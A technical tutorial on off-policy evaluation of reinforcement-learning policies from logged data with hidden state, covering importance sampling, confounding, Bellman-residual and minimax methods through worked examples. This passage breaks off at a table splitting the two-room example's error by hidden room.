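# Off-policy evaluation with hidden state: why Bellman-residual methods fail and what can replace them

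## What does it mean to evaluate a policy from logged data, and what is hidden state?

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how much reward a decision rule would collect, using only data that a different rule produced. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over many steps, a decision rule is called a policy. Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, trace the problem back to work that the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986.

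Off-policy evaluation is needed when a new policy is ready, running it might be costly or harmful, and the only evidence is a log from an older policy. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that a simulator good enough to test the policy is often hard to build, because the environment includes people, such as patients or users, who are hard to simulate accurately.

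For example, doctors treat septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, with the drug norepinephrine, but they disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients in California to derive a rule for when to start it. In three outside datasets, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. The researchers estimated the rule's performance from records of what clinicians had done, without treating anyone by the rule. The estimate favoured the rule by 31 points on the study's reward scale (95% confidence interval 15 to 52).

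How reliable such a number is depends on the correction for the difference between what the rule recommends and what the clinicians did, and on what the records leave out.

### States, policies and value

The simplest model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the records include everything relevant. At each step, the environment is in some state, the policy picks an action, a reward follows, and the environment moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and it means that knowing the earlier states as well would not change the probabilities (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*).

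A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value is the total reward it collects on average over an episode of $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right].$$

(Many papers use infinite episodes and discount later rewards, and the definitions carry over.) The subscript $\pi$ means that the average is over episodes $\pi$ would generate. Off-policy evaluation involves two policies: the logging policy $\pi_b$, which produced the data, and the target policy $\pi_e$, whose value we want to estimate. Most papers call $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, hence the $b$. We can estimate the logging policy's value by averaging the logged rewards. This doesn't work for the target policy, because it would generate a different mixture of episodes.

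### When the log misses part of the state

A hospital record captures only part of the condition that determines what happens next to a patient in septic shock. Kalimouttou and colleagues described each hour of a patient's stay using 14 changing features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and a fixed set of baseline characteristics. They had no data on the source of the infection or the microbe that caused it. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) critique the study in *ABC'S of AI* and warn of "state aliasing", where a model treats different situations alike because it cannot tell them apart. For example, two patients can have the same blood pressure this hour while one is recovering and the other is getting worse.

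A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this case. The true state still satisfies the Markov property, but it is latent, meaning the log does not contain it. At each step, the latent state determines the probability of each observation, and the policy chooses an action based on what it has observed. A reward follows, and the next latent state depends on the current one and the action. For the patient, the latent state includes the infection and the condition of the organs, and the observations are the hourly readings.

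Each step $h$ divides an episode into the history, which is the observations and actions before step $h$, and the future, which is those from step $h$ onward. A memoryless policy chooses an action based only on the current observation. Other policies may also use the history, like a doctor who checks whether blood pressure has been falling since the morning.

The history makes some latent states more likely than others, but it usually doesn't determine which one is the true state. The belief is the probability distribution over latent states given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues show how to update it by Bayes' rule. We first use the old belief and the action to predict the probability of each new state. We then multiply each probability by the chance that the state would produce the new observation, and rescale so that the total is 1.

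Their example is a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west; if a wall is in the way, the robot stays put. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares. It moves east and does not see the goal. The belief is now 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.74. The sequence of moves and observations shows where the robot probably is, even though no single observation can distinguish the three plain squares.

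Kaelbling and colleagues also explain that once this distribution, called the belief, is correct, more detail about past actions and observations adds no information about the current state.

The belief usually takes the current observation into account, but in off-policy evaluation it often uses only the history before that observation. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, note this difference in their own definition. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, follows the same convention, as does the definition of history above. Zhang and Jiang add that the belief depends on the environment and not on the policy. The history already contains the actions, so if the policy chose them from recorded information alone, its reasons for choosing them give no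 further information about the latent state.

### The two-room example

All of this can be computed by hand in a small example. Each episode has two steps. The first step always begins in the same state, with a blank observation and a choice between Left and Right. Left always leads to room A, and Right always leads to room B. At the second step there is no choice to make, and the room emits a signal $y$, which equals 1 with probability 0.8 in room A and 0.2 in room B. The reward is 1 in room A and 0 in room B, and the episode ends.

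The room is the latent state, and $y$ is the only observation that bears on it. The logging policy goes Left half the time and Right half the time. The target policy always goes Left, so it always ends in room A and its true value is 1. Only four kinds of episode can occur:

| Action | Room (not logged) | $y$ | Reward | Probability under logging policy | Probability under target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
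| Left | A | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Left | A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Right | B | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right | B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

At the second step, the belief assigns probability 1 to room A after Left and to room B after Right. Seeing $y$ afterwards doesn't change the belief, because the action already determines the room.

Now suppose that someone ignores the action and looks only at $y$. Under the logging policy, Bayes' rule gives

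$$P(\text{A} \mid y=1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8, \qquad P(\text{A} \mid y=0) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

These two numbers depend on both the rooms and the logging policy. If the logging policy had gone Left nine times out of ten, the probability of room A given $y=0$ would have been 0.69 instead of 0.2. Under the target policy, it is 1. The belief given the history does not depend on the policy in this way. After Left, it puts probability 1 on room A, regardless of which policy chose Left or how often that policy does so.

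The log stores the reward separately from the observation, and the reward depends on the room. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, also let the reward depend on the latent state. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, instead make it a function of the observation and the action. In the two-room example, that would mean including the reward in the observation, which would reveal the room. An analyst with the full log can still infer the room from the action or the reward, but the example tests methods that treat $y$ as if it were the state.

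### Importance sampling

The average logged reward in the two-room example is 0.5, which is the value of the logging policy. To get the target policy's value out of the same log, one can reweight the episodes. The action ratio is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of it. For Left it is $1/0.5 = 2$, and for Right it is $0/0.5 = 0$. Multiply each episode's reward by its ratio and take the average:

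$$0.5 \times (2 \times 1) + 0.5 \times (0 \times 0) = 1.$$

This is the true value, and the calculation used neither the room nor $y$.

The method is importance sampling, a classical statistical technique that Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied to evaluating policies in reinforcement learning. With several steps, an episode's weight is the product of its action ratios. Write $\tau_h$ for the history before step $h$, $o_h$ for the observation and $a_h$ for the action. The estimate from one episode is

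$$\left(\prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_e(a_h \mid \tau_h, o_h)}{\pi_b(a_h \mid \tau_h, o_h)}\right)\left(r_1 + \dots + r_H\right),$$

and the final estimate is the average over all logged episodes.

This estimate is unbiased even with a hidden state, meaning that its expected value equals $J(\pi_e)$ for any number of episodes. The probability of a complete episode, including its latent states, is the product of the probabilities of the initial state, each observation given its latent state, each action given the information available to the policy, and each move to the next latent state. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, so dividing the episode's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy cancels every factor that involves the latent state and leaves the product of action ratios. Weighting by that product therefore turns an average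 over the logging policy's episodes into an average over the target policy's episodes.

The argument requires coverage of actions, meaning that the logging policy must have a positive probability of taking an action wherever the target policy might take it. If the logging policy had always gone Right, the log would contain no episode from room A, and the ratio for Left would have a zero denominator.

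An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. In the two-room example, an episode contributes 2 or 0 with equal chance, so an average over 100 episodes typically misses the true value by about 0.1. Precup and colleagues also describe a weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. It is often more stable, and although it is biased in small samples, the bias vanishes as the log grows. In the two-room example, it returns exactly 1 once the log contains at least one Left. Kalimouttou and colleagues used this version for the vasopressin rule.

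Jiang and Xie observe that importance sampling ignores state altogether, which is why it applies directly to partially observed problems. Hidden state therefore does not by itself prevent us from estimating the target policy's value, as Uehara and colleagues also note. The drawback is that importance sampling needs a lot of data, because it multiplies one ratio per step and the product can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The methods that avoid such products in fully observed problems rely on the state to do so.

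### Confounded and unconfounded logs

The cancellation requires the logging policy's action probabilities to depend only on recorded information. If the latent state directly influenced the logged actions, the correct denominator would be the probability of the action given that state, which we can't compute from the log.

Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, describe a physician who tends to prescribe drug A to wealthier patients, who can afford it. Wealthier patients also tend to do better on any drug, and the data do not include wealth. Some invented numbers show the damage. Let half the patients be wealthy, and let 90% of them recover whichever drug they take, against 50% of the rest. The physician gives drug A to 80% of the wealthy and 20% of the others. A policy of giving everyone drug A would then have a recovery rate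 of 0.7. In the log, drug A appears in half of all cases, so importance sampling gives each of those cases a weight of 2, and the estimate is

$$2 \times (0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.82.$$

More data will not help, because the estimate converges to 0.82. If the log included wealth, the weights would be $1/0.8$ for wealthy patients and $1/0.2$ for the others, and the estimate would converge to 0.7.

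A log of this kind is confounded because the logging policy chose actions using information that is related to the outcome but missing from the log. The opposite condition is called sequential ignorability. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the requirement that the action at each step be independent, given the recorded history, of the states and rewards that would follow under each possible sequence of actions.

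Hidden state does not by itself cause confounding. The two-room log has a hidden state but is not confounded, because the logging policy in effect tossed a coin. Hu and Wager give a more realistic example, a health app that sends people prompts to exercise. A user's mood may affect the response and persist from one day to the next, but the app does not measure it. In a micro-randomized trial, the app draws each prompt at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it has recorded, so mood is a hidden state that the app does not use to choose its actions. Under Jajoo's definition, an unconfounded logging policy may use the whole recorded history but nothing else.

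Namkoong and colleagues note that clinicians act on what they see and on what patients tell them, but little of this reaches the electronic record. For example, an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also making the outcome worse. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that their study is susceptible to confounding. Even automated systems at technology firms often depend on features that nobody logged, according to Namkoong and colleagues.

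Confounded logs need their own estimators, which we cover in the section on logging policies that acted on unrecorded information. Until then, we assume that every log is unconfounded and that the logging policy's action probabilities are known, as in a randomized trial.

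## How do Bellman-residual and minimax methods work when the state is visible?

Suppose the log contains the full state $s_h$ at every step, and both policies choose actions based only on the current state. An estimator can then relate each step to the next, so it avoids the product of action ratios used in importance sampling.

### The Bellman equation and the error identity

Let $V_h(s)$ be the total reward that the target policy collects on average from step $h$ onward, starting from state $s$. Nothing follows the last step, so $V_{H+1} = 0$. By the Markov property, the rewards after step $h$ depend on the next state and not on how the episode got there. Their average is therefore $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$, and

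$$V_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h = s\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation. It averages over the target policy's actions, while the log contains the logging policy's. A single action ratio, $\rho_h = \pi_e(a_h \mid s_h)/\pi_b(a_h \mid s_h)$, corrects for the difference:

$$V_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_h\left(r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\right) \mid s_h = s\right].$$

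Many methods instead use the Q-function $Q_h(s,a)$, which is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. Its Bellman equation conditions on the action, so it needs no ratio.

Now take any candidate $\hat V$, right or wrong, with $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$. Its state-level Bellman residual is the amount by which it violates the equation:

$$\delta_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_h\left(r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\right) \mid s_h = s\right] - \hat V_h(s).$$

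These residuals determine the error of the value estimate. Along any episode, the sum of $r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \hat V_h(s_h)$ over all steps telescopes, leaving the total reward minus $\hat V_1(s_1)$. Averaging over the target policy's episodes gives

$$J(\pi_e) - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat V_1(s_1)\right] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[\delta_h(s_h)\right].$$

The telescoping is plain arithmetic. The Markov property comes in when we put $\delta_h$, which we computed from the log, into an average over the target policy's episodes. Once the state and action are fixed, both policies face the same probabilities for the reward and the next state, so the residual at $s$ is the same number for both. (If $s$ were only an observation, it could differ between them, which is where the trouble with hidden state begins.)

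Suppose the two-room log did record the room, and a candidate value function assigns 0.7 to the start, 0.7 to room A and 0.9 to room B. The residual at the start is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0 \times 0.9 - 0.7 = 0$. It is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ in room A and $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$ in room B. The target policy visits the start and room A, where the residuals add up to 0.3. This equals the gap between the estimate of 0.7 and the true value of 1. The larger residual in room B doesn't affect this error, because the target policy never goes there.

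So a candidate with zero residual in every state that the target policy visits gives exactly the right value, which is the reason to look for a small residual.

### The double-sampling problem

One obvious method is to choose the candidate with the smallest average squared residual over the log. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) traces the idea back at least to a 1985 paper by Schweitzer and Seidmann, who assumed full knowledge of a finite decision process. With that knowledge, one can compute the conditional average inside the residual, but a log usually contains only one sampled reward and one next state for each state.

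Suppose a state pays no reward and leads, with equal chance, to a next state worth 0 or a next state worth 2. The right value is 1, and with that value the residual is 0. But a single logged visit gives an error of $-1$ or $+1$, and the square is 1 either way. The average squared one-sample error is therefore 1. In general, if $Y$ is the sampled target (here the value of the next state) and $v$ the candidate's value for the current state,

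$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - v)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[Y] - v\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Two independent next states from the same starting point would solve the problem. The two errors can then be multiplied together, instead of squaring one of them. In the example, the product is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, so it averages 0 as it should. This is why the difficulty is called double sampling, and later papers usually cite Leemon Baird's 1995 paper *Residual Algorithms* for it. Antos and colleagues call drawing two samples unrealistic unless they can be generated with little effort. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) still lists double sampling as a central obstacle, and notes that nobody can generate paired next states from logged data.

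The extra variance is harmful because it differs between candidates. It depends on each candidate's own values for the next states, so minimising the squared one-sample error favours candidates whose values vary little. Antos and colleagues compare this variance to a smoothness penalty that the analyst cannot control.

The two-room example shows how much damage this can do. Let the candidate assign $x$ to the start, $a$ to room A and the correct 0 to room B. At the start, the weighted target is $2a$ after Left and 0 after Right. The average squared one-sample error over both steps is

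$$\tfrac12(2a - x)^2 + \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12(1 - a)^2,$$

and its minimum is at $a = x = 1/3$. With unlimited data and the room in plain view, the method returns 1/3 for a policy whose value is 1. The true values score 1, and the wrong ones score 1/3. The variance here comes from the logging policy's coin toss, so a Q-function, which conditions on the action, would avoid it. But a Q-function would not help if the environment itself were random, as in the example with next values 0 and 2.

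### How a helper function removes the variance

Antos and colleagues solved the problem by adding a second function. Write $e$ for the one-sample residual, $\rho(r + \hat V(s')) - \hat V(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state, and let $g$ be a helper function of the state. Consider

$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[e\, g(s) - \tfrac12 g(s)^2\right].$$

Within a given state, $e$ averages to $\delta(s)$, so the expression becomes $\delta(s) g(s) - \frac12 g(s)^2$. This is largest when $g(s) = \delta(s)$, where it equals $\frac12\delta(s)^2$. The maximum over all functions $g$ is therefore half the mean squared state-level residual. It has no variance term because $e$ enters the expression linearly, so the noise in $e$ averages out.

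In the example with next values 0 and 2, the correct candidate 1 leaves only $-\frac12 g^2$, whose maximum is 0. A candidate of 0.6 has errors of $-0.6$ and $1.4$, which average 0.4, so the best helper value is 0.4 and the score is 0.08, half of $0.4^2$. In the two-room example, the candidate with $a = x = 1/3$ now scores 1/9, and the true values score 0.

Antos and colleagues wrote an equivalent loss in a different form. They fit an auxiliary function to the sampled targets and subtract its squared error from the candidate's. Both errors contain the same variance from the sampled targets, so it cancels. If $g$ is the auxiliary function minus the candidate, their loss is exactly twice the expression above.

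This gives a minimax problem, in which we choose the candidate whose largest score over the helper functions is smallest. In practice, candidates and helper functions both come from limited classes, such as neural networks of a certain size, and a helper class can only detect violations that it can represent. If it contained only the zero function, every candidate would score 0. Realizability and completeness together rule this out. Realizability means the candidate class contains the true value function, and completeness means the helper class contains the Bellman residual of every candidate.

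### Learning a value function or a density ratio

*Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2020) avoids squares altogether. Its episodes are infinite, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, replaces the episode length. The paper also multiplies the value by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of a single reward. The density ratio $w(s,a)$ is the target policy's discounted frequency of visiting state $s$ and taking action $a$, divided by the frequency of that pair in the log.

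Their minimax Q-function learning picks a candidate $q$ using the loss

$$L(q, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[g(s,a)\left(r + \gamma\, q(s', \pi_e) - q(s,a)\right)\right],$$

where $q(s', \pi_e)$ is the average of $q$ over the target policy's actions in the next state. If $g$ happens to be the density ratio $w$, the loss turns the log's average into an average over the target policy's visits. By the error identity, it then equals the error of the value estimate. Nobody knows $w$ in advance, so the method minimises the largest absolute loss over a whole class of helpers. As long as $w$ is in that class, or is a weighted average of its members, the error cannot exceed the largest loss.

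This is a weaker requirement than finding the true Q-function. In the two-room example, the density ratio is 2 for Left at the start and in room A, and 0 for Right and in room B. Let the candidate assign $x$ to Left and $a$ to room A. Half the logged episodes go Left, so with the density ratio as the only helper, the loss summed over the two steps is $0.5 \times 2 \times (a - x) + 0.5 \times 2 \times (1 - a) = 1 - x$. The loss is zero whenever $x = 1$, even if $a$ is 0 or 50, because the errors at the two steps cancel. The estimate is then right even though the value for room A is wrong.

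Minimax weight learning swaps the roles. It learns $w$ and estimates the value as $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(s,a)\, r]$. The true density ratio satisfies a balance equation for every function $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[w(s,a)\left(f(s,a) - \gamma f(s', \pi_e)\right)\right] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(s_1, \pi_e)\right].$$

The equation holds because the target policy's visits to a state are either episode starts or discounted transitions into that state. When $f = Q$, the left side equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(s,a)\,r]$ by the Bellman equation, and the right side is the true value. Any candidate $w$ that satisfies the equation for $f = Q$ therefore gives the right estimate. The functions $f$ are the helpers here, and their class must contain the Q-function.

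| Method | What it learns | Condition on the learned class | Condition on the helper class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | Q-function | Contains the Q-function | Contains the density ratio, or averages to it |
| Minimax weight learning | Density ratio | Contains the density ratio | Contains the Q-function, or averages to it |
| Fitted-Q evaluation | Q-function | Contains the Bellman update of each of its members | No helper class |

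Both minimax methods require a bounded density ratio, and neither needs the logging policy's action probabilities. Uehara and colleagues also combine the two methods by taking the value computed from $q$ and adding the average residual of $q$, weighted by $w$. The combined estimate is correct if either $q$ or $w$ is correct, a property called double robustness.

If the candidates and the helpers are both linear in the same features $\phi(s,a)$, the minimax problem reduces to a set of linear equations. The candidate is $q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\alpha$, and $\alpha$ solves

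$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\phi(s,a)\left(r + \gamma\,\phi(s',\pi_e)^\top\alpha - \phi(s,a)^\top\alpha\right)\right] = 0,$$

with one equation for each feature. This is least-squares temporal differences, an older method that Antos and colleagues also recover from their loss. Weight learning with the same features gives the same final estimate.

Fitted-Q evaluation, the remaining row of the table, is the method practitioners are most likely to know. When episodes have a fixed number of steps, it works backwards from the end. It uses ordinary regression to predict the last reward from the last state and action, then the previous reward plus the fitted next value, and so on. When episodes are infinite, it repeats the regression, using the latest fit for the next value. Each regression holds the next values fixed, so their variance is the same for every candidate and double sampling causes no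 bias. Zanette (2023) points out in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* that if the iteration converges, the result also minimises the Antos loss.

### A finite-sample guarantee, and where it uses the Markov property

Zanette states a typical guarantee for the minimax method. Assume rewards between 0 and 1, a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ that satisfies realizability and completeness, and a density ratio of at most $C$. With $n$ independent logged transitions, and with probability at least $1-\eta$, the error in the (unscaled) value is at most of order

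$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C \ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\eta)}{n}}.$$

The argument has five steps:

1. The error equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average residual over the target policy's visits. This is the error identity, and it uses the Markov property, because the residual must be the same under both policies.
2. The size of that average is at most the root mean square of the residual. This is true of any average.
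3. Moving the mean square from the target policy's visits to the log multiplies it by at most $C$. The Markov property matters here too. It makes the residual a function of the current state and action, so we can compare how often the two policies reach a state and need not compare whole histories.
4. By completeness, the maximised helper score is half the mean squared residual over the log. This step doesn't need the Markov property. It works for whatever variables the helper functions take as input.
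5. By realizability, some candidate has a true score of zero, so the minimiser's mean squared residual is at most of order $\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\eta)/n$. The Markov property is the reason that a function of the state and action alone can satisfy the Bellman equation at all.

With a million candidates, $\gamma = 0.9$, $C = 10$, $\eta = 0.05$ and a million transitions, the expression comes to about 0.13, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10 (the bound also contains a constant that the formula leaves out). The size of the candidate class enters only through its logarithm. Using another policy's data multiplies the bound by a single factor of $\sqrt{C}$, whereas importance sampling involves a product of ratios over steps. This helps only if $C$ is moderate, because two policies that reach different parts of the state space can have a density ratio as large as that product.

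### Why a small residual can still go with a large error

Even when the state is visible, the residual can be a poor guide in practice. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons, both unrelated to double sampling.

The Bellman residual compares a candidate Q-function's value now with its value one step later, so an error that both share mostly cancels. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a candidate that is 1 too high everywhere has a residual of size 0.01. If its errors are instead $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the average absolute residual is 1, although its values are equally far off. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this $\gamma$, an average absolute residual of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100, even when both averages are taken over the target policy's own visits.

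The other problem is missing data. In an example with two states and no rewards anywhere, every true value is 0. If the log contains only the move from the first state to the second, a candidate that assigns 50 to the first state and $50/0.99$ to the second has a residual of exactly zero on the log. Any other number would work in place of 50, because the log has no data on what follows the second state.

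To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used simulated robot-control tasks. The target policy was a trained expert, and the logs came from the expert itself or from versions with increasing amounts of noise in their actions. The researchers compared direct minimisation of the squared residual with fitted-Q evaluation. The tasks and the target policy were deterministic, so a single sample gave the exact residual. Here are some of their results, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

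| Task and log | Squared residual, direct minimisation | Value error, direct minimisation | Squared residual, fitted-Q | Value error, fitted-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

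On every noisy log, across all five tasks, fitted-Q evaluation had a smaller value error than direct minimisation but a larger residual, often by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Choosing the method with the smaller residual would therefore have given the worse estimate each time. On Humanoid with the noisiest log, direct minimisation reduced the squared residual to 0.07, but its value estimate was still off by 63%.

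Fujimoto and colleagues found, however, that when the log came from the target policy itself, directly minimising the Bellman residual worked reasonably well, and among value functions trained by the same method, a smaller residual went with a smaller error.

Coverage and a good helper class only partly repair this. The error identity always holds, but it uses the signed residual averaged over the target policy's visits, whereas the experiments measured squared residuals. For the candidate that is 1 too high everywhere, the signed residual is $-0.01$ everywhere, and multiplying by 100 recovers the error of $-1$ exactly. A helper class that contains the density ratio tests this signed average. The problem is still hard, because estimating the value to within 1 requires measuring the average residual to within 0.01. This factor of 100 is the $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the guarantee.

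Squaring every residual separately also amounts to using an extreme helper class. In a deterministic task, it is equivalent to letting the helper take a separate, unconstrained value at each logged transition. Uehara and colleagues show that the squared Bellman error corresponds to a class containing every function up to a certain size, and they describe this class as too rich for any practical amount of data.

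The coverage assumption rules out the missing data in the two-state example, but the noisy robot logs violate it. The target policy always takes one exact action in each state, and the researchers deliberately added noise so that every logged action would differ from it. As a result, no finite density ratio exists. The experiments therefore don't contradict the guarantee, but they show what happens without coverage, which matters because many real problems combine continuous actions with a deterministic target policy. Fitted-Q evaluation did better because its regressions generalise from nearby actions and because it cannot adjust the next values just to make the residual small.

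### When is realizability enough?

Coverage and realizability are fairly natural assumptions, but completeness is harder to accept. If a candidate class is too small to contain the true value function, one can enlarge it. But each new candidate adds a residual that the helper class must also contain, so when the same class is used for both candidates and helpers, enlarging it can make the violation of completeness worse.

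The condition cannot be dropped without consequences. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) summarises the known limits. Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that, even with good coverage and a class that contains the Q-function of every policy, the amount of data needed can still grow with the number of states. Jia and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the class is only known to contain the target policy's Q-function, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the data consists of complete episodes.

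Tkachuk and colleagues found conditions under which a polynomial number of episodes is enough. The log must consist of complete episodes from a known logging policy and cover whatever any memoryless policy could reach, and the Q-function of every memoryless policy must be linear in $d$ known features. An error of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With $C = 2$, ten steps ($H = 10$), ten features ($d = 10$) and an error of 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, that is about $3 \times 10^{11}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case bound, so real problems may need far fewer.

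Zanette measures how badly completeness fails. His coefficient $\beta$ is the largest fraction of any candidate's residual that the class misses. It is 0 under completeness and at most 1. With realizability alone, the guarantee above still holds with its error bound multiplied by $1/(1-\beta)$. If $\beta = 0.7$, the bound is about three times as large, but it still shrinks to zero as the log grows. At $\beta = 1$, as in the hard cases in the impossibility proofs, the equations that these methods solve can have several solutions, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

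Another approach is to weight each regression in fitted-Q evaluation by the density ratio. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, explain that the unweighted method can diverge because it measures regression error over the log, while the Bellman update only reliably shrinks errors measured over the target policy's visits. The weighting removes this mismatch. They tested it with estimated weights on a version of the CartPole balancing task, using 25,000 transitions per log and target and logging policies that overlapped well. The gain was modest: average value error fell by 14.2%, from 6.000 to 5.148, and weighting helped in 44 of 50 logs.

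Minimax methods for estimating the weights again require a condition on the helper class. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, avoid this by estimating the density ratio iteratively. They start from a guess, compute the ratio it implies one step later, fit a function to the result, and repeat. They measure the error of each fit by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and each exact step multiplies this error by at most $\gamma$. Given coverage, the class only needs to contain the true density ratio, without any completeness condition. The ratio must also be positive wherever the log has data, which the two-room example violates because its ratio is 0 in room B.

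All of this is consistent with the impossibility results, which assume only that the analyst has a suitable class of value functions. Knowing a class that contains the density ratio gives the analyst extra information about where the target policy goes. Whether a given class contains the ratio depends on the environment, which is unknown.

Current minimax methods still depend on such choices. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) build the helper class from the log by predicting features of the next two states and letting the helper use those predictions. They also mix the usual residual with one that spans two steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, using only the two-step residual would lower the worst-case ratio of value error to residual from 100 to about 50, but would require multiplying two action ratios. They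 warn that a small tested residual need not mean a small value error unless the helper class is rich enough.

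## Why can a zero Bellman residual give the wrong value when the state is hidden?

In the two-room example, the log contains the signal $y$ but not the room. Suppose an analyst treats $y$ as the state at the second step and solves the Bellman equation with enough data to make sampling noise negligible.

The fitted value of each signal is the average reward that follows it in the log, which equals the probability of room A given that signal:

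$$\hat V_2(1) = 0.8, \qquad \hat V_2(0) = 0.2.$$

At the start, the action ratios of 2 for Left and 0 for Right then give

$$\hat V_1 = 0.5 \times 2 \times (0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.68.$$

The true value is 1, but the observation-level Bellman residual, which conditions only on what the analyst can see, is zero at the start and at both signals.

An analyst can't detect the problem by checking these conditions on the observations. The candidates and the helpers can include every function of $y$, so realizability and completeness both hold at the level of observations. The log also contains both actions and both signals. The failures that Fujimoto and colleagues described with a visible state came from missing data or from residuals that were small but not zero, and neither applies here.

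More data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong number. With 10,000 episodes, a 95% confidence interval around the estimate would run from about 0.66 to 0.70, and with a million, from about 0.678 to 0.682. Importance sampling on the same 10,000 episodes would give about 1, with an interval of similar width.

A Q-function doesn't help either. It assigns 0.68 to Left and 0.32 to Right, where the true values are 1 and 0. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.36, which can reverse a decision. If going Left also reduced the reward by 0.4, its true value would be 0.6, against 0 for Right. The fitted values would be 0.28 and 0.32, so the analyst would choose Right.

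### Where the error hides

Splitting the second step by room shows what happened:

| Signal | Room (not logged) | Probability in the log | Probability under the target policy | Reward minus fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | B | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0 | A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | B | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

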